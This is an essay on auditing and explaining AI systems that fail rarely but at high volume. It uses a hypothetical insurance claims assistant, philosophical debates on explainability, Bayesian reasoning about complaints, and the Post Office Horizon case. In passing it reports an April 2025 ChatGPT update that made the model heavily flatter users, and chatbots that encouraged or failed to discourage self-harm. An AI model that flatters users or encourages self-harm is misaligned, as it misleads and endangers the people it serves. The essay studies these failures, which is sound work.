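# Explaining and auditing AI systems that rarely fail across very many interactions

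## Error rates, error counts and the meaning of an audit

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer questions, sort applications and settle claims in numbers that no office staff could handle. Many of these systems seldom go wrong, but at high volume even a rare error recurs many times a day, and each wrong outcome looks much like the thousands of correct ones around it. Explaining and auditing such a system means finding the wrong outcomes, working out how they happened, and judging whether the system as a whole meets a stated standard.

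In a hypothetical example, an insurer runs an AI claims assistant that handles 10 million interactions a day. An interaction is one exchange or decision, from the input to the final output or action. One interaction in 10,000 ends in a failure, so the assistant produces 1,000 failures a day. The insurer's staff can carefully read 5,000 randomly chosen cases a day, so on average they read one failure every two days and leave about 1,999 others unread. Reading all of one day's interactions would take them 2,000 days.

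### Rate and count

The failure rate is the share of interactions that end in failure. The failure count is the number of failures in a period, which equals the rate multiplied by the number of interactions in that period. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to turn a failure probability from laboratory tests into an expected number of failures in use.

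The error rate can fall while the number of errors rises. Suppose the insurer's engineers halve the failure rate, to one in 20,000, while the business triples to 30 million interactions a day. Failures rise from 1,000 a day to 1,500, as they will whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the rate shrinks. The staff still read 5,000 cases a day, so they now find a failure every four days on average instead of every two. To them the problem seems to have halved, even though there are 500 more failures a day.

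Real services grow fast enough for this to matter. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sent 1 billion messages a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion by July 2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. To keep the daily number of failures steady over those seven months, OpenAI would have had to cut the failure rate by 60%. At the insurer's rate of one in 10,000, 2.5 billion messages would bring 250,000 failures a day. Weekly users rose from over 700 million in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, to more than 1.2 billion in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing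 up than at the start.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give an example in which the error rate fell while the number of errors rose. They estimated how many conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. They found no public source for this number, so they combined proxies: OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, its figures for how often successive models gave an undesired response, and estimates of total chatbot use. By their estimates, the relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million between 2024 and 2025 and the failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to about a third.

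The estimated totals are less reliable than the direction of the trend. OpenAI measured its percentages on what it called challenging conversations, which probably makes the totals too high, and Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. They describe their confidence as medium. The annual totals also hide a reversal. Combining the paper's inputs week by week gives about 30,600 failures a week in January 2024 and about 29,200 in December 2025, when use was seven times as high but the assumed rate had dropped to 8%. A fast enough fall in the failure rate can therefore outweigh growth in use, but nobody can tell from the rate alone whether it has.

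### What one refused claimant would receive

Suppose the day's 1,000 failures include a refused claim from a woman whose kitchen flooded when a pipe burst. Her policy covers burst pipes. The refusal is a failure because it is wrong by a standard the insurer set in advance, the terms of the policy in force. A claimant's dislike of an outcome does not make it a failure. A man whose policy excludes burst pipes may be just as angry about a refusal, but his policy does not entitle him to a different answer.

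Auditors have to define failure before they can count failures, and the count depends on the definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested several models on the same 90 prompts, with 9,000 generations per model. If incoherent text counts as failure, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS failed in 6.10% of its answers and Google's Gemma in essentially none. If failure means not refusing, Gemma does markedly worse, at 14.14%. Which model is more reliable depends on which kind of failure the operator of a service cares about.

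A record is the stored data about one interaction: the input, the version of the system, any material it retrieved, its intermediate steps, the output, and anything a person then did. The claimant's record covers the burst pipe, which even thorough general documentation of the assistant does not, but it is raw evidence that doesn't help the claimant until someone reads it.

Reading the record for that purpose is reconstruction, which means establishing from records what happened in one interaction. Suppose the record shows that the assistant retrieved last year's policy text by mistake, and that text excluded burst pipes. The claimant can use that fact, and will very likely get the refusal reversed. She does not yet have an explanation of the outcome, which is an account of why the system produced this output for this input. The model might have refused her even with the right text, perhaps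 because it misread the date of the damage. Reconstruction can succeed where explanation fails, and it may well be enough to get her the money.

Explaining her outcome is also different from explaining how the assistant works in general. The insurer could truthfully tell every claimant that the assistant compares each claim with the policy wording and past decisions, but that would not tell her why her own claim was refused. The literature does not always separate the two kinds of explanation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and decision-making, and explainability as making those processes understandable to people. A system could do well by both definitions while its operator remained unable to explain a particular person's outcome.

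Monitoring and audit concern the system more than the individual. In monitoring, the people who run a system check it continuously while it is in use. This might get the claimant an early correction if her case set off an alarm, but otherwise it mainly helps people who claim after her. In an audit, someone able to judge independently examines the system against a stated standard and reports a finding. The claimant would learn whether the auditor found that the assistant meets, say, a limit of one failure in 10,000, but her claim would remain refused even if the assistant passed. The auditor would examine her case only if it was drawn in the sample, and a sample of 5,000 from one day's interactions gives it a one in 2,000 chance.

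An audit differs from monitoring more in its independence than in its timing. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, call for audits that run continuously for as long as a system is in use, which makes them resemble monitoring. But a dashboard that only the insurer sees gives outsiders no finding to rely on. Companies do run internal audits, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders doubt their independence, partly because firms rarely publish the results. External auditors often see less. Vadlamani and colleagues explain that a company's own teams can usually inspect the model and its training, while regulators and trusted third parties get partial access and outside researchers can usually do no more than submit inputs and look at outputs. Such a researcher might estimate how often the assistant fails on test claims but could not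 see the record of the burst pipe.

The standard an auditor applies matters as much as the auditor's access to the system. ProPublica, a US news organisation, examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and argued that its false alarm rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk regardless of race. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that analyses of the same data can conflict in this way when nobody has settled which notion of fairness applies.

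### How often, which ones, and why

Debates about reliability often treat three questions as one: how often a system fails, which of its outcomes were failures, and why a given one failed. A test of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results, shows how much these questions differ. At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard test of factual accuracy. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reports that 85% of the answers were right in October and 91% the following February, after Google had moved to a newer model.

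The 91% figure addresses how often errors occur, and it is contested. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour comes from applying the error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an Overview, and *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) warns that such figures are difficult to pin down. Even if the 91% were exact, nobody would have a list of the people who were misled. Oumi could identify the wrong answers in its own test because the test comes with an answer key, but live searches have no key. Operators cannot count on complaints to reveal the errors either. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that in 79% of the failures it identified in chatbot conversations, the user gave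 no overt sign that anything was wrong.

Identifying a wrong answer does not establish its cause, either. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. One of the pages it linked to contained both years, which may explain the error. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the right website, which listed him. The links rule out a missing source, the most obvious explanation, and do not otherwise explain the error.

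The insurer is in the same position. If it knew that exactly 1,000 of today's 10 million interactions were failures, it still could not write to the people affected, because it would not know who they were. If it had their names, it could pay them all, but it would not know whether the refusals were caused by an old policy text, a misread date or something inside the model, so it could not say whether tomorrow's failures would have the same cause. The insurer could also explain the burst-pipe refusal completely without learning anything about its failure rate.

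### Cheap output and costly attention

A sample is enough to answer the first question, but the other two require work on individual cases. An AI system can process more cases at almost no cost per case, while a person still has to examine each one. After a price cut on 30 July 2026, OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens (units of text, often parts of words) and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, its low-cost model, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI có 1 tỉ người dùng*. If a claim takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs a tenth of a cent to process, and the insurer's 10 million interactions cost $10,000 a day. If a careful reading takes six minutes, the 5,000 cases take 500 hours to read, or a working day for about 60 people. Doubling the volume would add $10,000 a day in model fees and require about 60 more people to read the same share of cases.

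The July cut lowered Luna's price by 80% in one step, but the time a person needs to read a file does not fall comparably. Lower prices also bring in more work. Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said of the cuts that cheaper AI widens the range of tasks worth doing. An obvious solution is to have another model do the reading, as Oumi did with the Overviews, but The Star points out that the checking model also makes mistakes.

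Many of these problems are older than AI. A tax office or a bank that clears millions of cheques also has a low error rate but a high error count, too few inspectors, and errors that no customer reports. AI systems combine the volume of conventional software with unpredictability closer to that of human clerks. Conventional software also handles each extra case at negligible cost, but a programmer can read the rule that a payroll program applied, run the same input again and get the same result. Two clerks may decide the same file differently, but every extra file costs wages, and a supervisor can ask the clerk what happened.

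Failures in these systems are particularly hard to examine because the models are opaque and their outputs vary. Verma and colleagues count the complexity of large models among the main technical barriers to auditing, because nobody can tell from a model's workings why it gave a particular output. Google may also return an accurate Overview for a query and a wrong one for the same query seconds later. If the insurer reran the burst-pipe claim and the assistant approved it, that would not show what had gone wrong the first time.

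Audits can also go out of date quickly because AI systems change often. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists 29 dated releases and updates to ChatGPT and related OpenAI products in about a year. Many only added features, such as voice on the Mac, but some changed how the model behaved. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it after a backlash. When Google moved AI Overviews to the newer model, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, but the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. An audit from October would have been out of date by February on both accuracy, which had improved, and ease of checking, which had worsened.

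## Whether good performance makes explanation unnecessary

The insurer could reply that it need not explain individual outcomes at all, because an assistant that gets 9,999 interactions in 10,000 right has earned people's trust. Philosophers have defended versions of this reply, mostly with medicine and scientific computing in mind. In full, the argument runs:

1. People may rightly rely on a process that reliably produces right outcomes.
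2. A long record shows that this system is reliable.
3. Explaining its outcomes would add nothing to its reliability.
4. So nobody has to explain its outcomes.

The argument draws a conclusion about the duty to explain from premises that concern only when people may rely on a system, so it must also assume that explanations serve only to support reliance. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, traces this assumption to an outcome-based view of justice, on which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcomes often enough. He notes that none of the philosophers he criticises frames the argument in those terms.

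### Reliance without insight

Medicine offers the most intuitive support for relying on good performance without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019, in a paper that Buijsman discusses, that people should not hold AI to a higher standard than these drugs. London thinks that where causal knowledge is poor, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms the patients whose diseases go undiagnosed.

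Aspirin is a weaker parallel than it looks, because even when nobody knew how the drug worked, a doctor could tell a patient that she was getting it for her headache. The refused claimant with the burst pipe has no such answer. London argues more convincingly that doctors' judgements about individual patients also rest partly on associations they cannot fully report. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) makes a similar point about science. It can be rational to trust a scientist's manual classification of data, even though irrelevant features can unconsciously influence the scientist and nobody can inspect the scientist's mind to rule this out.

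*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) supplies the general theory, developed for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. Durán and Formanek call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that justify its result. If knowledge required such a survey, nobody could learn anything from a large simulation. To avoid that conclusion, they adapt process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, which doesn't follow if a bad machine made today's cup by luck.

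Durán and Formanek put the simulation in the place of the machine and call the result computational reliabilism. If a person's belief results from a reliable simulation, the belief is justified, even though the person cannot follow the computation. Goldman's theory does not require the person to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect researchers to give reasons for thinking so, and they identify four sources of such reasons:

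- verification that the software solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation of the results against measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree (their example compares two epidemic simulations, one that models individual Italians and one that models populations linked by travel)
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

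A long record is only one of these sources, so an insurer that could cite no other would have a weak case even under the theory most favorable to it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medical AI. They imagine a reliable algorithm that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that its reliability justifies medical staff in believing its results but is not enough to justify acting on them. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The algorithm's reliability does not settle which doctor is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of this reasoning in their published reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, but still see grounds for fear. The distinction between believing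 a result and acting on it matters more for the insurer than for a hospital, because the claims assistant itself refuses claims, with nobody in the doctor's position to decide whether to act on its output.

Krishnan's 2020 case against interpretability as a goal is the broadest of these defences. As Buijsman summarises it, she argues that three purposes of explanations can be met in other ways: reliability is enough to justify trust in an output, statistics on outcomes are enough to detect discrimination, and knowing which features the machine used is enough when its output conflicts with a person's judgement. She also doubts that "interpretability" has a precise meaning when applied to algorithms.

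### Reasons for the person affected

The claimant could accept that the assistant is reliable and still want to know why it refused her. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a moral right to explanation on an interest in informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and further them within an institution. It includes planning ahead under the institution's rules and getting mistakes corrected afterwards. She thinks hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid are legitimate and fair only if they allow informed self-advocacy. Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020) gives the examples of banks that use AI to deny credit, landlords who screen tenants with automated background checks, and judges who consult AI on bail. People can avoid an insurer more easily than a court, at least until they have a loss to claim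 for.

These arguments apply even if the AI is reliable, or if no AI is involved. A human bureaucracy that gave no reasons would violate the same right. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, likewise start from a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect us and that we do not understand. If these philosophers are right, the insurer cannot meet the claimant's request for an explanation by citing its record.

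*No right to an explanation* argues that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. A more conciliatory response is that the person should get something other than an account of the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma argue that a patient's autonomy suffers when a system offers only one treatment, whether or not anyone understands the system, and that the patient needs a doctor who can explain the available treatments and their risks.

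*Justifiability and AI (2026)* makes this second response more precise by distinguishing motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it. Explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, which the paper argues AI systems cannot provide, but justifying one requires only normative reasons. An insurer could justify a refusal by citing a clause in the current policy that excludes the damage. No such clause excludes the burst pipe, so an insurer that honestly tried to justify that refusal would discover the failure, whatever had happened inside the model.

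In practice this gives the claimant most of what she needs, but somebody, or some other system, would have to look for the clause in every refusal. The claimant might also agree with the insurer about the clause and the facts but not about what follows from them. If the pipe had leaked for a week before it burst, for example, they might disagree about whether the damage was "gradual" and therefore excluded by the policy. Buijsman points out that access to the data lets people correct wrong or missing facts, but that they have to know the reasoning to challenge it.

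Explanations can also leave people in a worse position than supporters of explanation expect. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed the decision. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as moving to a new home or giving up alcohol. The parents learn how to reach their goal, but they have little choice except to obey a system whose reasoning they cannot question. This is an objection to explanations that consist only of instructions, but not to giving people reasons they can dispute.

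### Groups that an average can hide

When the overall failure rate is one in 10,000, some people can still face a much higher risk. Suppose 20,000 of the day's 10 million interactions concern mobile homes, and the assistant gets 3% of those wrong, or 600. If the other 9.98 million interactions produce 400 failures, the overall rate is one in 10,000, but the rate is about one in 33 for owners of mobile homes and one in 25,000 for everyone else. The 5,000 cases that staff read each day would include about ten about mobile homes, with a failure among them roughly every three days. In the extreme case, the assistant could fail all 1,000 members of a group and keep the same average, provided it failed no one else.

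Reliability can also differ from place to place. Durán and Jongsma themselves observe that Watson for Oncology, an AI system that advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A system's record at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it will be at another.

The defenders reply that performance should be measured more carefully. Krishnan holds that anyone with access to the distribution of outcomes can find bias without looking inside the model, and London would restrict a system to tasks for which varied real-world data have confirmed its accuracy. This reply is partly right. A table of failure rates by type of policy would reveal the 3% failure rate, which an explanation of one mobile-home refusal would not. A system can also score well on tests and still count as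 unreliable under computational reliabilism. Buijsman gives the example of a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. It might pass an accuracy test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

But testers have to think of the right groups before they can count failures in them. Buijsman cites Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. A tester could easily have compared day with night or rain with sunshine without thinking of a low moon. Knowing the true reasons for even a few failures could suggest which groups to count, although examining the failures carefully might sometimes be just as useful. For example, the moon's shape and colour make Tesla's mistake easy to understand afterwards.

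### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A well-known medical example shows that explanations can improve reliability even when a model is accurate. Rich Caruana and colleagues worked on models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. The most accurate was a neural network, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld it from people who depended on it. The accuracy score did not reveal this problem, and Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could see and adjust.

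London replies to this case too, arguing that the network correctly predicted deaths under standard care and that the mistake would be using it to decide who should get care, a different task for which nobody had tested it. The reply is fair, but it assumes that people recognise when the task has changed. The doctors who looked up the ranking could easily have taken "risk of death" to mean need for treatment, and a readable model gave the developers a chance to notice the difference before any patient was harmed.

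The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and, as Durán and Jongsma report, would exclude black-box algorithms from sensitive fields such as medicine. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on interpretable systems might defeat the purpose of using AI. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, a charge that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to answer in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. The strength of the charge depends on how much accuracy an explainable model gives up. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability, so in some applications the loss may be close to zero.

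Buijsman's own objection is that the final outcome often depends on how people use a system's output, so an accurate system does not help if they use it badly. In one experiment he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

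The evidence that explanations improve people's performance is mixed. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments, showing people which features influenced an output made little or no difference to their performance. He suggests that these methods never gave people real understanding, which is plausible but makes his view harder to test. A few studies did find that people performed better with explanations designed for the task. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better outcomes despite these difficulties, there is no argument against it based on outcomes.

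Explanations may also mislead people. Durán and Jongsma point out that an explanation usually comes from a second algorithm that describes the first, so people then need grounds for trusting the second. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations (2025)* warns that users who mistake such descriptions for the system's reasons may form false expectations and rely on the system too much. Human explanations can mislead too. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

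These are reasons to test explanations, but they don't show that true explanations are useless. Durán and Jongsma list transparency as a further indicator of reliability, alongside the four from computational reliabilism, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations add nothing. That claim looks like the weakest of the insurer's three premises, and even its supporters do not fully accept it.

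### A choice between two claims assistants

Suppose the insurer can buy either an assistant that is right 99.99% of the time and gives no reasons, or one that is right 99.9% of the time and gives its true reasons for every outcome. Developers may be unable to build the second one. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar doubts that people can expect an explanation for every prediction of a very large model. But assuming it exists lets us consider how valuable true reasons are separately from whether current methods provide them. At 10 million interactions a day, the assistant that gives no reasons would fail 1,000 times and the one that explains itself 10,000 times.

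A user who is about to file a claim would probably choose the opaque assistant, because her risk of a wrong outcome is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. Over 100 interactions, if failures are independent, the chance of at least one wrong outcome is about 1% with the opaque assistant and nearly 10% with the other. She might choose differently if she expected to get mistakes corrected, or if she wanted to know the rules before deciding what insurance to buy.

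A low failure rate doesn't help the woman with the flooded kitchen now that the assistant has failed her. If it had told her that it refused the claim because her policy excludes burst pipes, she could have checked her policy and sent the insurer the right page. She therefore has good reason to want an explanation, but it is less clear that she has good reason to prefer the assistant that gives one. That assistant fails 10,000 people each day and the opaque one fails only 1,000, so at least 9,000 of those 10,000 would have had the right outcome from the opaque one. Most of them would presumably have preferred being paid to getting a true explanation of why they weren't.

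The explaining assistant can still do better if its explanations lead to enough corrections. Suppose people correct a share *a* of the opaque assistant's failures and a share *b* of the explaining assistant's. Each day the opaque assistant leaves 1,000 × (1 − *a*) failures uncorrected, and the explaining one leaves 10,000 × (1 − *b*). The explaining assistant leaves fewer only if *b* is greater than 0.9 + 0.1*a*. If nobody corrects the opaque assistant's failures, people must correct more than 90% of the explaining assistant's. If they correct half of the opaque assistant's, they must correct more than 95% of the explaining assistant's.

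Those numbers would be hard to reach. Users gave an overt sign of trouble in 21% of the chatbot failures that Potts and Sudhof identified. If users of the explaining assistant did so at the same rate, and failures were corrected only when they did, 7,900 failures a day would remain uncorrected. Explanations would surely lead more refused claimants to object, but people whose claims the assistant wrongly paid would still have little reason to complain.

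A regulator would have to consider both how many failures occur and whether they can be corrected in time. For chemotherapy doses, where a correction may come too late, the opaque system looks better if its accuracy is real. The case for explanations is stronger when an insurer can reverse a refused claim within days, particularly if the explanations also let engineers remove common causes of failure. If most of the explaining assistant's 10,000 failures came from a few outdated policy texts, correcting those texts might soon make it the more accurate of the two. But it would have to eliminate nine-tenths of its failures to match the opaque assistant, and engineers could find some of the opaque assistant's faults by studying patterns in its outputs.

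The regulator also cannot assume that the 99.99% figure is true, as one can in a thought experiment. True reasons for the assistant's decisions would give the regulator another way to check the insurer's claim, including for groups whose results are hidden by the average. Pamuk wants public bodies to justify the system as a whole, by standards set by a political process, so that citizens can contest how it distributes benefits and burdens. A regulator could demand this kind of justification for either assistant, but it would not get an individual refused claimant her money.

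Buijsman proposes a way to avoid the choice. He describes a health insurer whose AI system pays claims automatically when they score high enough and passes the rest to employees, who decide without seeing any advice from the system. An opaque model can then speed up payments, while every refusal is made by a person who can give reasons for it. This may well be the best arrangement for a claims department of ordinary size. But if the assistant passed on 1% of its 10 million daily interactions, employees would have to decide 100,000 files a day, and the insurer would need about 1,200 people instead of 60 to read them.

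## What a low error rate says about one disputed outcome

Only one in 10,000 of the day's 10 million outcomes is a failure, so the assistant was almost certainly right about any one drawn at random. The insurer has less reason to be confident about the claim of the woman with the flooded kitchen, because she complained about it, and people presumably complain more often when something has gone wrong.

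### How much a complaint changes

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It takes a prior probability, which is how likely something is before a new piece of evidence arrives, and turns it into a posterior probability, which takes the evidence into account. If F means that an outcome was a failure and C means that the person complained, the rule is:

P(F given C) = P(C given F) × P(F) / P(C)

The prior, P(F), is the failure rate of one in 10,000. Suppose that 10% of the people whom the assistant wrongs complain, and that everyone else complains in one of every 10,000 interactions, perhaps after misreading a policy. The day's 1,000 failures then lead to 100 complaints, and the 9,999,000 correct outcomes lead to about 1,000, so about one complaint in 11 is justified. Given a complaint, the probability of a failure is about 900 times the prior, but the assistant was still probably right.

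The calculation is easier to extend in the form of odds. Before the complaint, the odds of a failure are 1 to 9,999. A complaint is 1,000 times as likely after a failure as after a correct outcome (10% against 0.01%), and multiplying the odds by this number, the likelihood ratio, gives about 1 to 10. The ratio depends heavily on how often people complain about correct outcomes:

| Complaints about correct outcomes | Justified complaints a day | Unjustified complaints a day | Share justified |
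|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 interactions | 100 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |
| Once in 10,000 interactions | 100 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 11 |
| Once in 1,000 interactions | 100 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The failure rate is the same in every row, so the insurer cannot use it to judge how likely a complaint is to be justified. It would have to check a sample of complaints to see how many are. Even in the last row, a complaint is about 100 times as likely as a random interaction to involve a failure, but checking complaints would miss the 900 failures that nobody complains about.

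The complaint is also only the first piece of evidence about her case. Suppose staff find in the record that the assistant retrieved last year's policy text, which happens in 30% of justified complaints and 0.1% of unjustified ones. The likelihood ratio is 300, so the odds move from 10 to 1 against a failure to 30 to 1 in favour of one, and its probability rises from 9% to about 97%. Together, the complaint and the outdated text have outweighed initial odds of almost 10,000 to 1 against a failure.

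### Which cases to count

The starting figure of one in 10,000 may not apply to her claim, because it is the rate for all interactions, many of which may be much easier than a claim for water damage. Statisticians call the group used to calculate a rate the reference class, and every case belongs to many such groups. Her claim is an interaction with the assistant, a household claim, a burst-pipe claim, and a claim under a policy whose wording changed last year. The assistant may have a different failure rate in each of these groups.

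Whether a complaint is probably justified can depend on which group's error rate is used. In the earlier example, the assistant failed owners of mobile homes 3% of the time and everyone else once in 25,000. If both groups complain at the rates used to calculate that one in 11 complaints is justified, about 97% of complaints from owners of mobile homes are justified, but only about 4% of the others are. One in 11 is the correct average over all complaints, but it is much too low for owners of mobile homes and much too high for everyone else.

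Using a narrower class would help, but it would leave fewer cases from which to estimate a rate. The narrowest class contains only her claim, so its failure rate is either 0% or 100%, and the parties disagree about which. Philosophers have not agreed on a general rule for how narrow the class should be. In practice, the insurer should at least look for features of the claim that could plausibly affect reliability. An assistant that retrieves policy texts may well confuse two versions of the same policy, so the change of wording is a reason to distrust the overall rate for her claim, even if nobody has measured a better one.

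### The gatecrasher

Suppose the insurer has the right rate and no other evidence. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a number can ever be enough to decide a case against someone. L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets and sue one spectator for the price of admission, with no evidence except these numbers. Civil courts find for the side whose case is more likely than not to be true, and the probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%. Yet most people think the organisers should lose. Cohen pointed out that they could win against all 1,000 spectators in the same way, and so collect a second payment from the 499 who had already paid.

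The insurer would be using its failure rate in the same way, but as a defence. The odds after a complaint would be 10 to 1 in its favour, so it would win all 1,100 of the day's disputes, including the 100 in which it was wrong.

Philosophers disagree about what the organisers' evidence lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a person must have a suitable causal connection with what that person did. Seeing the man climb the fence causes an honest witness to testify against him, but the head count has no such connection with him in particular. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that evidence should be sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the man had paid. In that case the witness would probably have had nothing to report, but the count would have changed by only one. They connect sensitivity with incentives, since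 a man who expects to lose in court whether or not he pays has little reason to pay. Martin Smith's test is whether a mistake would call for an explanation. A false report from the witness would call for one, such as bad light or a grudge, but no explanation is needed if the man simply turns out to be one of the 499 who paid.

The insurer's failure rate does badly on all three accounts. It would be practically the same whether or not the assistant had wronged this claimant, and one more failure would not be surprising when there are 1,000 a day. But following these accounts can make a court less accurate. If 999 of the 1,000 spectators had climbed the fence, a court that ignored the count and relied on eyewitnesses would probably make more mistakes than one that relied on the count and ignored eyewitnesses.

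Frederick Schauer and others reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court believes an eyewitness who saw something from close by in good light because such witnesses are usually right, and it accepts a DNA match because the same profile would rarely come from someone else. This seems right, and it makes the line between statistical and individual evidence much less sharp than the gatecrasher case suggests. But if all evidence is statistical, so are the complaint and the record, and the insurer still has no reason to rely on the failure rate alone when it has better evidence in its own files.

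### Fifty thousand bugs

The Post Office in Britain made much the same argument as the insurer, with far worse consequences. In 2000 it introduced Horizon, a computer system that kept its branches' accounts. Horizon was conventional software, not AI, although *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists it among AI system failures. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmasters who ran branches under contract compared their cash and stock with Horizon's figures and had to pay any shortfall. Many said the shortfalls were not real. Courts nevertheless convicted hundreds of subpostmasters on evidence that the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes as false.

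Nearly 600 subpostmasters sued. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause of their shortfalls. It processed about 6 million transactions a day and had produced some 3 million monthly branch accounts, so the disputed ones were a tiny fraction of the total. The trial judge, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, quotes at length the calculation that Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, built on these figures:

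1. An average of 13,560 branches over 19 years produced about 3 million monthly accounts.
2. If a bug struck 16 times in those years, the chance that it struck a given branch in a given month was 16 in 3 million.
3. The claimants' branches handled only 0.37 times as many transactions as the average branch, which reduced the chance to about 2 in a million.
4. For a one in ten chance that some such bug had caused a £1,000 error in a given claimant's accounts that month, Horizon would have needed 50,000 different bugs of this size.
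5. The experts had found only a handful, so the claimants could not credibly blame Horizon.

The first four steps give a reasonable estimate for a branch and a month picked at random, if bugs occur at random. The mathematician Jeremy Dawson, in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, compares the conclusion to arguing that a murder defendant is almost certainly innocent because the British homicide rate is only one in 100,000 a year. The police did not pick the defendant at random, and the claimants were not a random sample either, because they were people who had reported shortfalls.

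Once a shortfall exists, a court has to compare the possible causes, and the others may be as rare as bugs. Suppose that in every million monthly accounts, bugs cause two unexplained shortfalls of £1,000, theft by subpostmasters causes two more, and nothing else causes any. A bug is then very unlikely to cause such a shortfall in any one monthly account, but when a shortfall does appear, the chance that a bug caused it is one in two.

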